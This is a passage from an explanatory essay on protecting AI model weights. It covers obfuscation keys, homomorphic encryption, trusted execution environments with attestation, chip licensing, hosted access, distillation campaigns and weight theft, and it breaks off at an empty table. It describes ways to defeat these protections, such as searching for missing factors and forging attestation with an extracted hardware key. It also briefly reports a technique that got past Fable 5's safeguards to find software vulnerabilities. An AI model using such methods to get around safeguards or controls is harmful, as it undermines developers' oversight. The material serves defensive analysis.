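KeyObf, a newer scheme described in *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026), uses smaller keys. It multiplies the weights in some layers by a factor α and corrects for this later in the calculation by multiplying by 1/α. It splits the correction into two factors, one in the model and one in the key. For example, if α is 0.2, the correction is 5, which could be split into 0.2 in the model and 25 in the key. Without the key, that part of the calculation comes out 25 times too small.

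Each user gets a personal key that decrypts a file containing the missing factors, so the developer can add a customer without changing the model. The program won't run if the key is wrong. This scheme improves on a simple licence check because the model gave invalid answers when the researchers bypassed this check, whereas a version without the split factors worked normally.

In tests on six small image models with CIFAR-100, KeyObf left average accuracy almost unchanged, at 71.38% compared with 71.39%, but nearly doubled the time the models took to run.

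KeyObf also shows why a key's length can be misleading. A 256-bit master key generates the missing factors, but an attacker can search for the factors directly and only needs to find values that are close enough. With one factor for each of ten places in the model, an automated search restored most of the accuracy in all three trials, using at most 2,000 attempts in each. With 88 or more factors, the search failed every time. This is encouraging but far from proof that the larger sets of factors are safe, because a real attacker could make many more than 2,000 attempts.

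There are no published results for ADALOC or KeyObf on large language models. KeyObf's tests included no language models at all. Wang and colleagues tested ADALOC on versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa with between about 110 and 140 million weights, and the task was to classify text, not write it. They leave generative models to future work and warn that these models' abilities may be spread more widely across the weights, which could make a small key less effective.

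Another method, TaylorMLP, does have results for models that write text. In *Taylor Unswift*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2024) applied it to Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Phi-2, the largest of which has about eight billion weights. The method uses no key and replaces some of the weights with the coefficients of a Taylor series, a long sum that approximates the original calculation. Users can run the model but are not supposed to be able to recover the original weights.

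The disguised Llama model kept its average accuracy of 44% on four tests but took more than four times as long to produce each piece of text, or about ten times as long with more terms in the sum. People are meant to try the slow version and ask the developer for the real weights if they want to use the model at scale. TaylorMLP is therefore more like a trial version than a lock. It does little to stop someone who needs only a few harmful answers, and approved customers receive the original weights anyway.

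### Calculating with encrypted weights

Homomorphic encryption makes a model fully dependent on a key, because the customer's computer runs the model without ever decrypting the weights. This is possible because some kinds of encryption preserve arithmetic. For example, a developer could hide the weights 2 and 5 by multiplying them by a secret number, 7, and send the customer 14 and 35. With the inputs 3 and 4, the customer calculates 14 × 3 + 35 × 4 = 182. The developer then divides by 7 to get 26, the correct answer to 2 × 3 + 5 × 4.

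This toy version is easy to break, so real schemes add random noise to each encrypted number. The noise grows with every operation, especially multiplication, and eventually makes the answer unrecoverable. In a long calculation, the computer has to repeatedly reduce the noise with a slow procedure called bootstrapping. Many schemes also can't directly compare two numbers, so they use additions and multiplications to approximate steps like ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

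Researchers have run neural networks this way since CryptoNets in 2016, which Song and colleagues describe as the first application of homomorphic encryption to neural networks. They also credit Lee and colleagues with introducing bootstrapping to this field, which made it possible to run ResNet-20, an image classifier with only about 270,000 weights.

Those projects encrypted the user's pictures to hide them from whoever ran the model. Protecting the weights is harder in one respect, because after the first layer both the weights and the intermediate results are encrypted, and multiplying two encrypted numbers takes more computation than multiplying an encrypted number by an unencrypted one.

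Song and colleagues say homomorphic encryption takes several orders of magnitude more computation than ordinary computing, which fits Cheng and colleagues' range of 1,000 to 100,000 times. Even at the low end of that range, a customer who normally needs eight processors would need about 8,000 to get answers at the same speed, assuming the work could be divided perfectly among them. The encryption also doesn't hide the model's architecture.

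If the computing overhead of running encrypted weights ever fell far enough, the developer would have the control that a product key doesn't give it. It could cut off a customer immediately by refusing to decrypt any more answers, and a stolen copy of the encrypted weights would be useless without its cooperation. But customers would lose the offline use and privacy that most of them want.

### The customer has both the file and the key

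The other locks have a simpler weakness. They are designed to stop an outsider who has stolen the file without the key, but a licensed customer needs both to use the model, and anyone who can copy the file can usually copy the key too.

Alam and Mukhopadhyay assume that the attacker knows everything except the key. Song and colleagues assume that licensed users may study the model but won't deliberately share their keys. These assumptions are sensible for testing a lock against theft by outsiders, but they leave out dishonest customers, whom a licensing system also has to deal with.

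In several designs, the customer can share a working model without passing on the key. AdvParams and ADALOC put the original values back before the model runs, and the hard locks decrypt the weights as the model loads. The computer's memory then contains an ordinary working model that the computer's owner can copy. AprilPyone and Kiya's method and KeyObf do not restore the original weights, but the customer can still share the locked file together with the scrambling order or the missing factors.

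If Meta had locked LLaMA before the model leaked, it would have had to give every approved researcher a key, and a researcher who wanted to leak the model could have posted the key with the weights. The lock might still have made the weights useless to a hacker who stole them from a researcher's computer without the key.

Locks also don't help a developer withdraw access. A key that works today will work on the same file in five years, because nothing in the calculation depends on the date. The developer can issue a new key with the next version, but the old key will still unlock the old version. KeyObf gives each user a personal key, but all of those keys decrypt the same missing factors, so cancelling a customer's key has no effect if that customer has already saved the factors. Song and colleagues leave revocation to future work.

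A lock is still useful when the file and the key are in different places, for instance against an employee who can read the file but not the key. But ordinary encryption already protects the file then, with better-tested security and no loss of accuracy. To protect the model from the customer as well, the developer would need a place on the customer's premises, hidden from the customer, to keep the key and run the unlocked model. Alam and Mukhopadhyay suggest a security chip for the key, and Wang and colleagues want a protected part of the processor to hold ADALOC's missing weights, so both designs depend on hardware to keep the model from a dishonest customer.

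## Keys released only to approved hardware, and licences for chips

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor designed to hide its contents from anyone with access to the machine, including its owner. If weights were readable only inside a TEE, a customer could run a model on its own premises without being able to copy it. The argument that one dishonest licensee is enough would then fail, because its second step assumes that owners can read whatever their machines hold.

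Without this kind of protection, whoever supplies the computer can read anything in its memory, according to *Security Model* by Cohere, a Canadian AI developer. Cohere wrote it for customers who worry about their own data, which is the usual reason for using TEEs. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) describes a service that Cohere designed so that neither it nor the cloud company can read what customers send to a model.

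Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) treats keeping the customer's data secret and keeping the model secret as separate goals that one system can serve together. Its examples of keeping the model secret include supplying a model for use on customers' own premises without sharing the weights or the architecture. Pattern Labs is a security company that works with AI developers.

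### How a TEE works

Most of a computer's memory is on chips separate from the processor. In a common design, the processor encrypts data before sending it to those chips and decrypts it on the way back. The key stays in a part of the processor that no software can read. The operating system still decides where data goes in memory, but it can read only the encrypted version. The processor also turns off the debugging tools that programmers use to watch a program run. An observer can still see which parts of memory the program uses, as Gloria Z points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026).

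Early TEEs had little memory and could only run software written specially for them. Newer processors from Intel and AMD can protect an entire virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system, so ordinary programs can run inside it.

A language model also needs graphics processors, which do most of the arithmetic and have their own memory. Nvidia's H100 has a confidential mode in which it exchanges encrypted data with the main processor. In one arrangement, the main processor decrypts the weights inside its TEE, re-encrypts them for the graphics processor and sends them across. In another, only the graphics processor has the key, and the main processor passes along data that it can't read.

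Gloria Z considers this technology less mature on graphics processors than on main processors. Nvidia described a preview on Google's cloud in 2026 as the first cloud service to offer it on the company's Blackwell graphics processors. A frontier model is also too large to fit in one TEE, so the links between the graphics processors that share it need protection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave those links outside the scope of their paper.

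### Attestation

A developer can't easily inspect a machine in a customer's building, so it needs evidence that the TEE is genuine and running the right software. Attestation provides this evidence in a report signed by the processor.

As the machine starts, it computes a hash of each piece of software before running it, and combines that hash with the previous ones. The result is called a measurement. In a typical scheme,

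> mₙ = H(mₙ₋₁ ‖ H(cₙ))

where cₙ is the nth piece of software, mₙ is the measurement after that piece, H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two strings of bits. Changing one character in any piece changes the final measurement. Software that loads later can add to the measurement but can't undo what is already in it.

The processor puts the measurement into a report and signs the report with a key. It certifies that signing key with a unique secret key that the manufacturer gave it at the factory. Anyone can follow the chain of certificates from the report back to the manufacturer.

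Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) shows how a customer can use this. The Stanford group built a system for private conversations with a model in the cloud. Before the user's computer sends any of the conversation, it requests evidence from the server's main processor and graphics processor, and compares the measurement with a value the group has published.

A model developer can use the same evidence to decide who gets a decryption key. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, describes the usual pattern, in which the model's owner keeps the keys in its own secure hardware and releases them only to a TEE whose attestation matches an approved policy.

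### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, published an open standard based on this pattern, called the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM). Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reports that it was released as a developer preview with a software kit and a set of tests.

The manifest is a file that identifies the encrypted weights and sets the conditions for unlocking them. These include the measurements of the approved software and the kind of evidence the hardware must supply. Both the model's builder and a custodian sign the manifest. The custodian runs the key broker, the server that hands out decryption keys. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, explains the procedure in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*:

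1. The customer's machine asks the broker for a challenge, a fresh value that works only once.
2. The main processor signs evidence that ties together the challenge, the measurement of the running software and a newly made public key. If the policy requires it, the graphics processor supplies evidence too.
3. The broker checks the manifest, the signatures and certificates, the measurement, and whether the evidence is fresh. It also checks that nobody has revoked any of the credentials.
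4. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the model's decryption key with the new public key and sends it. If anything fails, it sends no key.
5. The machine must renew its permission at set intervals. If it doesn't, it has to stop serving the model and wipe the key.

The challenge prevents a customer from recording good evidence and resending it after changing the software. Quake's unlocking program also used a challenge, but anyone with the disc had everything needed to calculate the answer. In WCM, the answer requires a secret key stored in the processor, not in the software.

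The evidence in the second step serves the same purpose as the installation ID in Windows XP. Windows calculated that ID itself, so Microsoft's server could not verify that an unmodified copy of Windows had produced it. In WCM, the processor signs the evidence. The evidence also covers the software that will handle the weights, whereas the Windows hardware hash described only the computer.

In the third step, Microsoft's server looked up a product key, while the WCM broker checks a machine and its software, so WCM has no code that a customer could post on a forum. However, an approved measurement doesn't identify the customer, because anyone running the same software would produce the same value. A developer that wants to admit only paying customers also has to know which machines or accounts belong to them.

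The fourth step differs most from activation. Somebody who removed the check from Windows no longer needed Microsoft's certificate. But the WCM broker sends a key that the machine needs to decrypt the weights, so removing a check from the software does not help an attacker. Changing the software also changes the measurement, and the broker then does not send the key.

The new public key in the evidence also makes another machine's evidence useless to an attacker. An attacker with an unapproved machine could ask for a challenge, pass it to an approved machine, and send that machine's evidence to the broker as its own. The evidence is genuine, so the broker would accept it. But the broker encrypts its reply with the approved machine's public key, and only that machine's TEE has the matching secret key, so the attacker couldn't read the reply.

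The fifth step resembles the expiring licence that Shevlane suggested, except that the program enforcing the expiry date runs inside the TEE, and the broker has checked it. Once the key is gone, the customer has only an encrypted file.

As with any expiring licence, a shorter term lets the developer withdraw access sooner but risks more interruptions. The software also needs a reliable clock, because a customer could otherwise delay the expiry by slowing or resetting the time. A site with no outside connection would need a key broker on its own network, as with Microsoft's Key Management Service, which would put the broker in the customer's building as well.

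### What the approved software does

Attestation shows which software is running but not whether it is safe. Siddique warns in his Agentic AI Foundation article that an approved program with a function for exporting the weights can still export them. The developer therefore has to examine every way the program could write out the weights or the key, and repeat this for each update.

The customer has its own reasons to examine the program, because the program will read everything the customer asks. According to Kerner, Cohere plans to publish all the software behind its encrypted service so that auditors can confirm it doesn't record or leak data. A frontier developer may be less willing to publish its software, because the program that runs a model can reveal the model's architecture and the techniques that make it fast. Gloria Z lists this as an open problem.

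Unlike a product key, the same mechanism could give a developer some control over how customers use a model. Gloria Z suggests requiring every request to pass through safety filters and a log inside the TEE. A developer could approve only software that includes the filters, and a customer that removed them would lose the key. The developer wouldn't need to read the customer's requests, but it would have to rely on automatic filters, which would make mistakes that nobody outside the building could see.

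### What OPAQUE has tested

OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers, which it rented from Microsoft's and Google's clouds. It also reports that two independent builds of its software kit produced identical output across 5,948 files. Identical builds help outsiders confirm that a program comes from the published code, but they aren't evidence that the code is secure.

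The tests on real hardware show that the steps can work together when everyone follows the rules. They don't cover the case that matters most to a model developer, where the customer owns the machine, keeps it in a private room and wants to extract the weights.

Pogorelec reports that the public demonstration runs both the broker and the customer's side in one ordinary Python program, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. Siddique used it to make two requests. The broker released the key for the first, which contained the approved measurement, and refused the second, which contained a different measurement, as if somebody had modified the software. This confirms that the broker applies its rules correctly to the evidence it receives. But the demonstration loads no weights and uses no TEE, so it can't show whether a real processor would keep a key secret.

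OPAQUE's test suite has similar limits. Its 91 checks cover manifest signatures, key release, renewal rules and the records kept for derived models, and all of them passed. But they use made-up certificates instead of the chip makers' real ones, and they don't verify graphics processors. Siddique calls the run a self-test, not an independent certification. He also notes that a Python program marking a key as wiped doesn't prove that the key has gone from a production machine's memory. Withdrawal depends on wiping the key, so a developer would have to test the wiping on the hardware it plans to use.

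There is support for the general approach from organisations that don't sell it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a RAND report that defines five security levels for model weights. The top two are meant to withstand theft by state-sponsored groups and by the most capable governments, and for these RAND strongly recommends confidential computing where it is available. It sets three conditions:

- The TEE must include protection against physical attacks.
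- The key that encrypts the weights must originate in the TEE and stay there.
- Auditors must examine and sign the code in advance, and confirm that it doesn't leak the weights.

WCM doesn't obviously meet the second condition, because the broker holds the model's decryption key before sending it. A thief who broke into the broker could take the key without defeating any attestation, so the custodian would have to protect the broker at least as well as the customer's machine.

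The first condition is harder to meet when the model is on a customer's premises, because a hostile customer can take a machine apart and spend months on it. A cloud company has a reputation to protect and normally does not want to cut open its own processors.

### When somebody extracts a hardware key

Researchers have documented physical attacks on processors of this kind. Such an attack is especially damaging if it reveals the secret key used to sign attestation reports. According to Pogorelec, OPAQUE refers to the research on these attacks and doesn't claim to have solved the problem.

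The broker can't detect this from the signature. It verifies a report by checking the signature against the report's text and the public key. A match shows that somebody with the secret key signed that exact text, but not where the key was at the time, so a signature made on an attacker's laptop would pass just like one made inside the processor.

An attacker with an extracted key could therefore sign a false report that approved software is running in a genuine TEE. A fresh challenge wouldn't prevent this, since the attacker could include it in the report before signing. The attacker would also put its own public key in the report. The report would pass all of the broker's checks, and the broker would use the attacker's public key to encrypt the model's decryption key.

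As with the leaked Windows XP volume key, the signature is genuine, so the problem stays hidden until somebody discovers the leak. The chip maker can then revoke the compromised processor's certificate, and the broker will refuse that processor's reports. But an attacker needs only one successful request to decrypt the weights, and revoking the certificate afterwards protects only models the attacker hasn't yet obtained.

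A broker could reduce the danger by accepting only processors that it has registered to particular customers. An attacker would then need the key from one of those processors, and a key taken from a second-hand machine would be no use. This wouldn't stop a registered customer from attacking its own machine.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic make the service provider responsible for guaranteeing that the hardware's secret key hasn't leaked. That works when the provider is a cloud company. When the customer runs the hardware, the guarantee would have to come from the customer, the very party the developer is trying to protect itself against, so in practice the developer depends on the chip maker's design.

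Gloria Z, who wrote her assessment during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and not for a vendor, thinks the biggest problem is auditing hardware. A developer can read the approved software's source code but can't easily check that a finished chip contains only what its maker intended. She still thinks TEEs are promising, partly because companies already have commercial reasons to improve them.

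TEEs therefore weaken the second premise but do not eliminate it. The hardware's owner can no longer read the weights by opening a file or running a program with full privileges, and has to attack the processor instead. Few ordinary customers could or would do that. A hostile government might, and it would need to succeed only once to obtain the weights.

### Licences that switch on a chip

In January 2024, two groups of researchers proposed offline licensing, which puts the licence on the AI chip instead of the model. The chip performs a set amount of computation and then stops until it receives another licence. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a simple version that manufacturers could add by updating the chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls its basic operation.

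The proposal grew out of American export controls, which since October 2022 have restricted who may buy advanced AI chips. A smuggled chip works as well as any other, but with offline licensing it would stop working once its licence ran out. A regulator could also withhold licences more widely if developers discovered that a new AI system was very dangerous.

Each licence in Petrie's design is a small file with a device number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the regular ticks that time a chip's operations. The regulator signs the file with its secret key, and the chip's firmware contains the public key. When the chip starts up, or has used up its previous allowance, it looks for a licence that passes four tests:

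- The device number matches the chip.
- The licence number is higher than any the chip has already used.
- The allowance is a sensible number and not, for example, negative.
- The regulator's signature is valid.

If the chip finds a licence, it permanently records the licence number, adds the licence's allowance to a meter and starts work. The meter counts down as the chip runs. When the meter reaches zero, the chip stops and checks for another licence, and it cannot compute anything without one.

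Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which a chip running at two billion cycles a second would use up in just under six days. He chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely follow the time a chip spends running. A cycle count doesn't show what kind of work a chip is doing, but he aimed only to switch chips on or off.

The arrangement is much like a signed product key tied to one machine. It works without a network connection, since the owner can email a list of device numbers to the regulator and carry the licences back to an isolated site. If each licence lasted six days, the 2,560 chips in the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos would need about 160,000 licences a year, so software would have to handle most of the administration.

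### What the firmware design requires

Customers can replace a program that loads weights, and the chip licence depends on preventing them from doing the same to the firmware. Petrie lists the features a chip needs and ranks them by importance.

| Security feature | Purpose | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware verification and rollback protection | The chip runs only firmware signed by its maker, and won't return to an older version without licensing | High |
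| Permanent memory that an attacker can't easily change | Records used licences and holds the device number | High, unless the chip requests a new licence at every start |
| Attestation of the firmware version and licence use | Shows the regulator that a chip has the new firmware and that its owner isn't saving up licences | Medium |
| Several independent usage meters | Lets the chip compare readings and detect interference | Medium |
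| Evidence of tampering, or resistance to it | Helps inspectors find altered chips, or disables a chip under attack | Medium |

Nvidia's public description of the H100 implies that it has the features of high importance, but Petrie couldn't tell how much of its secure memory was free for recording licences. He thought a chip might have only tens or hundreds of unused bits. If each licence used up one bit, a chip with 100 unused bits and a working life of five years would need licences lasting about 18 days each. A regulator's refusal to issue a new licence could then take up to 18 days to have any effect, or longer if the owner had saved some licences.

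Petrie calls the design a "somewhat opinionated best guess" and says it isn't fully secure. Without changes to the hardware, somebody could defeat it by physically attacking the chip. He expects such attacks to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. That difficulty would help prevent the training of a frontier model, which takes a great many chips, but would help much less against uses that need only a few.

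The firmware is another weak point. If the manufacturer signs a version with a serious flaw, an owner who never updates it can exploit the flaw indefinitely. Somebody who obtained the manufacturer's signing key could make altered firmware look genuine, and somebody with the regulator's key could issue unlimited licences. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, so that one stolen key isn't enough. He also recommends independent testing, rewards for people who report flaws, and unannounced inspections.

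The design would also be slightly inconvenient, because a chip would lose the rest of its allowance when somebody turns it off. Storing the remainder securely would need memory that the chip can rewrite but an attacker can't.

Petrie estimated in 2024 that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six, and that manufacturers could deploy it within a year. A version built into the hardware would take two to four years.

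### Chip licensing in 2025 and 2026

A year later, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) described research on licensing AI chips as still at an early stage. The report, which Petrie co-wrote, grew out of a workshop in August 2024. Its nearest commercial precedent was Intel On Demand, which sells customers licences to unlock extra functions on certain processors. Intel's scheme shows that a chip can enforce a licence, but it was built for sales, where Intel loses a fee if a customer occasionally cheats.

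According to O'Gara and colleagues, researchers don't yet know which measure of computation is hardest to falsify, whether existing firmware checks are strong enough for this purpose, or how to manage licences across hundreds of thousands of chips. A licensed chip could also slow down instead of stopping when its allowance ends, but it isn't clear how well current chips would resist attempts to avoid the slowdown.

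They give most attention to physical tampering. Much of the work on protecting chips concerns small devices such as smart cards. An AI chip draws hundreds of watts, so a sealed case has to let out a lot of heat without giving an attacker a way in. The instruments used to examine and alter chips are also getting cheaper. A case that wipes the chip's keys when it senses an intrusion would offer stronger protection, but false alarms could be costly. If each chip had one false alarm in ten years, a cluster of 10,000 chips would have almost three a day.

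Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) want governments to be able to halt dangerous training runs, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* includes offline licensing among the tools for this. One of the researchers works for PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, so they have a reason to present the tools as feasible. They still rate the firmware version of offline licensing as having low resistance to tampering. For stronger protection, they look to a proposed device that would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof box with a second processor monitoring it. They expect the device to need several years of research.

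Offline licensing was still a proposal in 2026. When Gloria Z reviewed the field in June, she grouped it with other hardware proposals whose main drawback is that they take a long time to deploy. She was more hopeful about TEEs, which people can already buy.

### Controlling computation or controlling weights

A chip licence limits how much a chip computes but doesn't control who has a model's weights. A licensed chip will run a stolen model as readily as a legitimate one, since the firmware in Petrie's design counts clock cycles regardless of what the chip is calculating. Someone who has the weights can also run them on chips without the mechanism, including those sold before it existed. O'Gara and colleagues would exempt gaming hardware from monitoring to protect privacy, which makes sense if the aim is to monitor large training runs but leaves many unmonitored machines that can run smaller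 models.

Training a model also takes far more computation than producing an answer with it. A language model performs roughly two operations per weight for each piece of text it writes, so a model with 100 billion weights needs about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations for an answer of 1,000 pieces. The 10²⁶ operations that California's law uses to define a frontier model would be enough for 500 billion such answers. If a regulator limited an organisation to a ten-thousandth of that computation, the organisation could not train a frontier model, but it could still produce 50 million answers with a stolen one.

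Chip licences could still make large-scale misuse harder. A group that wanted to run thousands of copies of a stolen model would need many chips, and a regulator might refuse to license them. The licences do almost nothing to help a developer stop one customer from keeping a model after its contract ends, unless that customer has no other use for its chips.

Al Ramiah and colleagues treat control of the weights as a separate mechanism, which they call model locking. AI chips would encrypt the weights during training, and the developer would need a key from an outside body before it could release the model or move it to other hardware. This resembles WCM, except that the protection starts before anyone has a readable copy, and a regulator, not the developer, decides when to release the key. They estimate model locking would take one to five years to develop and say it would need secure hardware.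 It would also not stop the developer from misusing the model.

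## Checks made on the developer's own servers

Encryption, locks and TEEs are all meant to protect a file kept in the customer's building. With hosted access, the developer, or a cloud company working with it, keeps the file and runs the model on its own servers, and customers send requests over a network. Whoever owns the machine running a model can usually copy the weights, so hosted access keeps the model off machines the customer owns.

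An online check is much stronger when the model runs on the developer's own servers, even if the check only looks up a code in a list. In Windows activation, software on the PC enforced the result of the server's check, and the owner could alter that software. With a hosted model, the server enforces the result itself. If it rejects a request, the model does not process it, so there is no answer to unlock. Users can alter any program on their own computer, but this changes only the requests it sends.

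The wrapped model that Cheng and colleagues give as an example of a bad design would work well on the developer's own servers, because users of a hosted model cannot delete the signature check. The server can also check every request, not only the first.

### What hosting adds

Shevlane distinguishes controls on how people use a model from controls that stop them altering or reproducing it. Both kinds are possible when the model runs on a customer's machine, but the developer then has to build most of them into the software. For example, a developer that doesn't want its model used for medical diagnosis could remove medical text from the training data, but this would also make the model worse at harmless tasks. If the developer hosts the model, it can instead ask customers what they want it for and turn away those who mention diagnosis.

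Hosting the model also lets the developer check whether customers use it as they said they would. Shevlane gives the example of a company using GPT-3 to build a chatbot for mathematics questions. The company's program puts each question into a fixed template that includes examples of the chatbot declining to discuss other subjects. OpenAI receives the whole template with every request, so it could notice if the company turned its product into a general chatbot.

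The developer can limit how many requests each customer makes and give trusted customers more access than others. It can also change the rules after release. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a technique that bypassed the safeguards of Fable 5, a new Anthropic model, and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's response, a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers) that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Customers didn't have to install anything, but they couldn't keep the old version, even though the new classifier blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

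The developer can withdraw a model just as easily by no longer answering requests. Customers may have saved earlier answers but can't get new ones.

Customers could still adapt or study a model hosted by its developer. Shevlane suggests that a customer could propose further training, which the developer would vet and carry out. A researcher could send the developer an analysis tool and receive the results without seeing the weights. These services require servers and staff, which he thinks may be too much for many academic laboratories. He proposes a shared organisation that would host models from many developers and employ experts to decide who gets access to what.

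### False identities

A server can correctly verify an account without identifying the person using it, since some users have stolen credentials and others open accounts under false names. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Many honest customers would need more than the average of about 670 exchanges per account, so a cap on each account would have done little to stop the campaign.

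The American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) described similar methods in a joint advisory about Chinese AI developers. They say Chinese companies hide the origin of their requests by using resellers, share premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and spread their activity over several providers so that no single provider sees all of it. The agencies recommend looking for signs such as new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and comparing records across developers, cloud companies and resellers.

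A developer can close a fraudulent account as soon as it finds one, whereas it could not cut off access to a copied file. The person behind the account can still open another and keep everything the model has already written.

### Training a rival model on the answers

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. Developers often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A rival can also distil a developer's model without permission and without obtaining its weights. The resulting model may have some of the same abilities, and the original developer can't monitor it or switch it off.

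Theorem 3 in the OML paper estimates how many answers an attacker needs. The attacker has a family of candidate models, H, whose answers are numbers between 0 and 1. It collects N inputs drawn independently at random, together with the original model M's answer to each. It then chooses the candidate, ĥ, whose answers to those inputs have the smallest average squared difference from M's. The theorem says that for some constant C, if

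> N ≥ C × (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average of (ĥ(x) − M(x))² over new inputs is at most ε.

Here ε is the error the attacker will tolerate, δ is the chance of failing to achieve it, and d is the family's pseudo-dimension, a measure of its flexibility. Roughly, d is the largest number of inputs for which the family contains a model matching every possible pattern of high and low answers. The attacker needs more answers to narrow down a more flexible family. Halving ε quadruples the number of answers needed, while δ has much less effect because it appears only inside a logarithm.

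The proof assumes that M is in the family. M matches its own answers perfectly, so the best candidate has no error on the N examples. A standard result in learning theory is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate's average error on new inputs is within a constant times √((d + log(1/δ))/N) of its error on the examples. The copy's error on new inputs is therefore no larger than this bound. Setting it equal to ε and solving for N gives the theorem.

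Cheng and colleagues conclude that a developer must keep the number of approved answers below a limit of this form. Exceeding the limit lets this attack succeed, but staying below it isn't necessarily safe, because another attack might need fewer answers. For example, their own notes give the number needed for a model that answers only yes or no as proportional to (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε. With ε = 0.01 and a large d, and ignoring constants, that is about 460d answers instead of 10,000d.

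The theorem also doesn't give a developer a usable number, because it leaves C unspecified. It counts answers but not the computing power needed to find the best candidate, which could be enormous for a large neural network. It assumes random inputs, whereas a real attacker would choose questions about the abilities they wanted.

By the theorem, if C were 1 and d were 100 billion, an attacker would need 10 trillion answers to reach ε = 0.1. Anthropic's accusation involved 16 million exchanges, about 600,000 times fewer. Even if the rival could learn separately from 1,000 pieces of text in every exchange, the total would still be about 600 times too small. But the theorem's attacker learns everything from M's answers, while a real rival already has a capable model and wants to improve it at particular tasks, such as writing software. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to how many answers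 a developer can safely sell.

American accusations of unauthorised distillation increased during 2026. Uren (2026) reports in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* that in June Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of the largest known campaign against its models. In their September advisory, the three agencies named six Chinese companies and said they had extracted billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, since at least late 2024. The agencies alleged that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that on 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation.

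The advisory is strong evidence that the American government takes the accusations seriously, but some of its details are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after the original R1.

*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, formerly of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He called the accusations an attempt to hold back China's progress and said that distillation is common across the industry. Anthropic agrees that distillation is common and often legitimate. Its complaint is about false accounts and broken terms of service, which his second point doesn't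 address.

The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers to make them less useful as training data. This could work even when the developer isn't sure enough to close an account. But an honest customer who looked suspicious would also get worse answers and might never find out why.

A customer with a local copy of the model could also distil it, with no limit on queries and no monitoring, so keeping the weights on the developer's servers doesn't create the risk of distillation.

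### Stealing the weights from the developer

A thief who takes the weights from the developer's servers has a readable file, and none of the server's checks apply to it. Hosting reduces the number of places where this can happen. If each organisation had a 1% chance of a leak per year, a figure made up for illustration, a developer and three cloud partners would have about a 4% chance of at least one leak in a year, while a thousand licensees would almost certainly have one. The real risk at a frontier developer could be higher than 1%, because its servers attract much more skilled attackers than an ordinary customer's do.

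In its 2024 report on securing model weights, the source of the five security levels, RAND identified 38 distinct ways to attack the weights. It advised developers to keep all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems and to reduce the number of people with access. Developers can do this with hosted access, but every local licence puts the weights on another system that they don't run.

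Anthropic described some of its measures in May 2025, when it strengthened security for Claude Opus 4. Two people had to approve access to the weights, and the company was limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held them. It aimed these measures mainly at sophisticated attackers who don't work for governments, so they fell short of RAND's top two security levels.

Limiting outgoing data works because a weights file is much larger than an answer. An answer of 1,000 word pieces takes about four kilobytes, so a 200-gigabyte file is as large as 50 million answers. A group of machines limited to sending one megabyte a second could still deliver 250 such answers every second, but stealing the file would take more than two days. The limit has to apply to each group of machines separately, because a service with hundreds of millions of users may send more than 200 gigabytes of answers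 a day in total. Limiting outgoing data also does not stop an employee who can carry away a drive.

Attackers are getting faster. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who used AI to go from one stolen developer credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. They also took more than a terabyte of data, over five times the size of the 200-gigabyte file, from another company, a technology provider. A frontier developer should be better protected than these victims, but it may have only hours to respond once somebody gets in.

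### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, a government order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all users within hours. The two share an underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer and was for a small group of trusted partners working on cyber defence.

On 12 June, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence before giving any "foreign person" access to either model, wherever that person was. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, says Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties in the letter.

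| Date in 2026 | What happened | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
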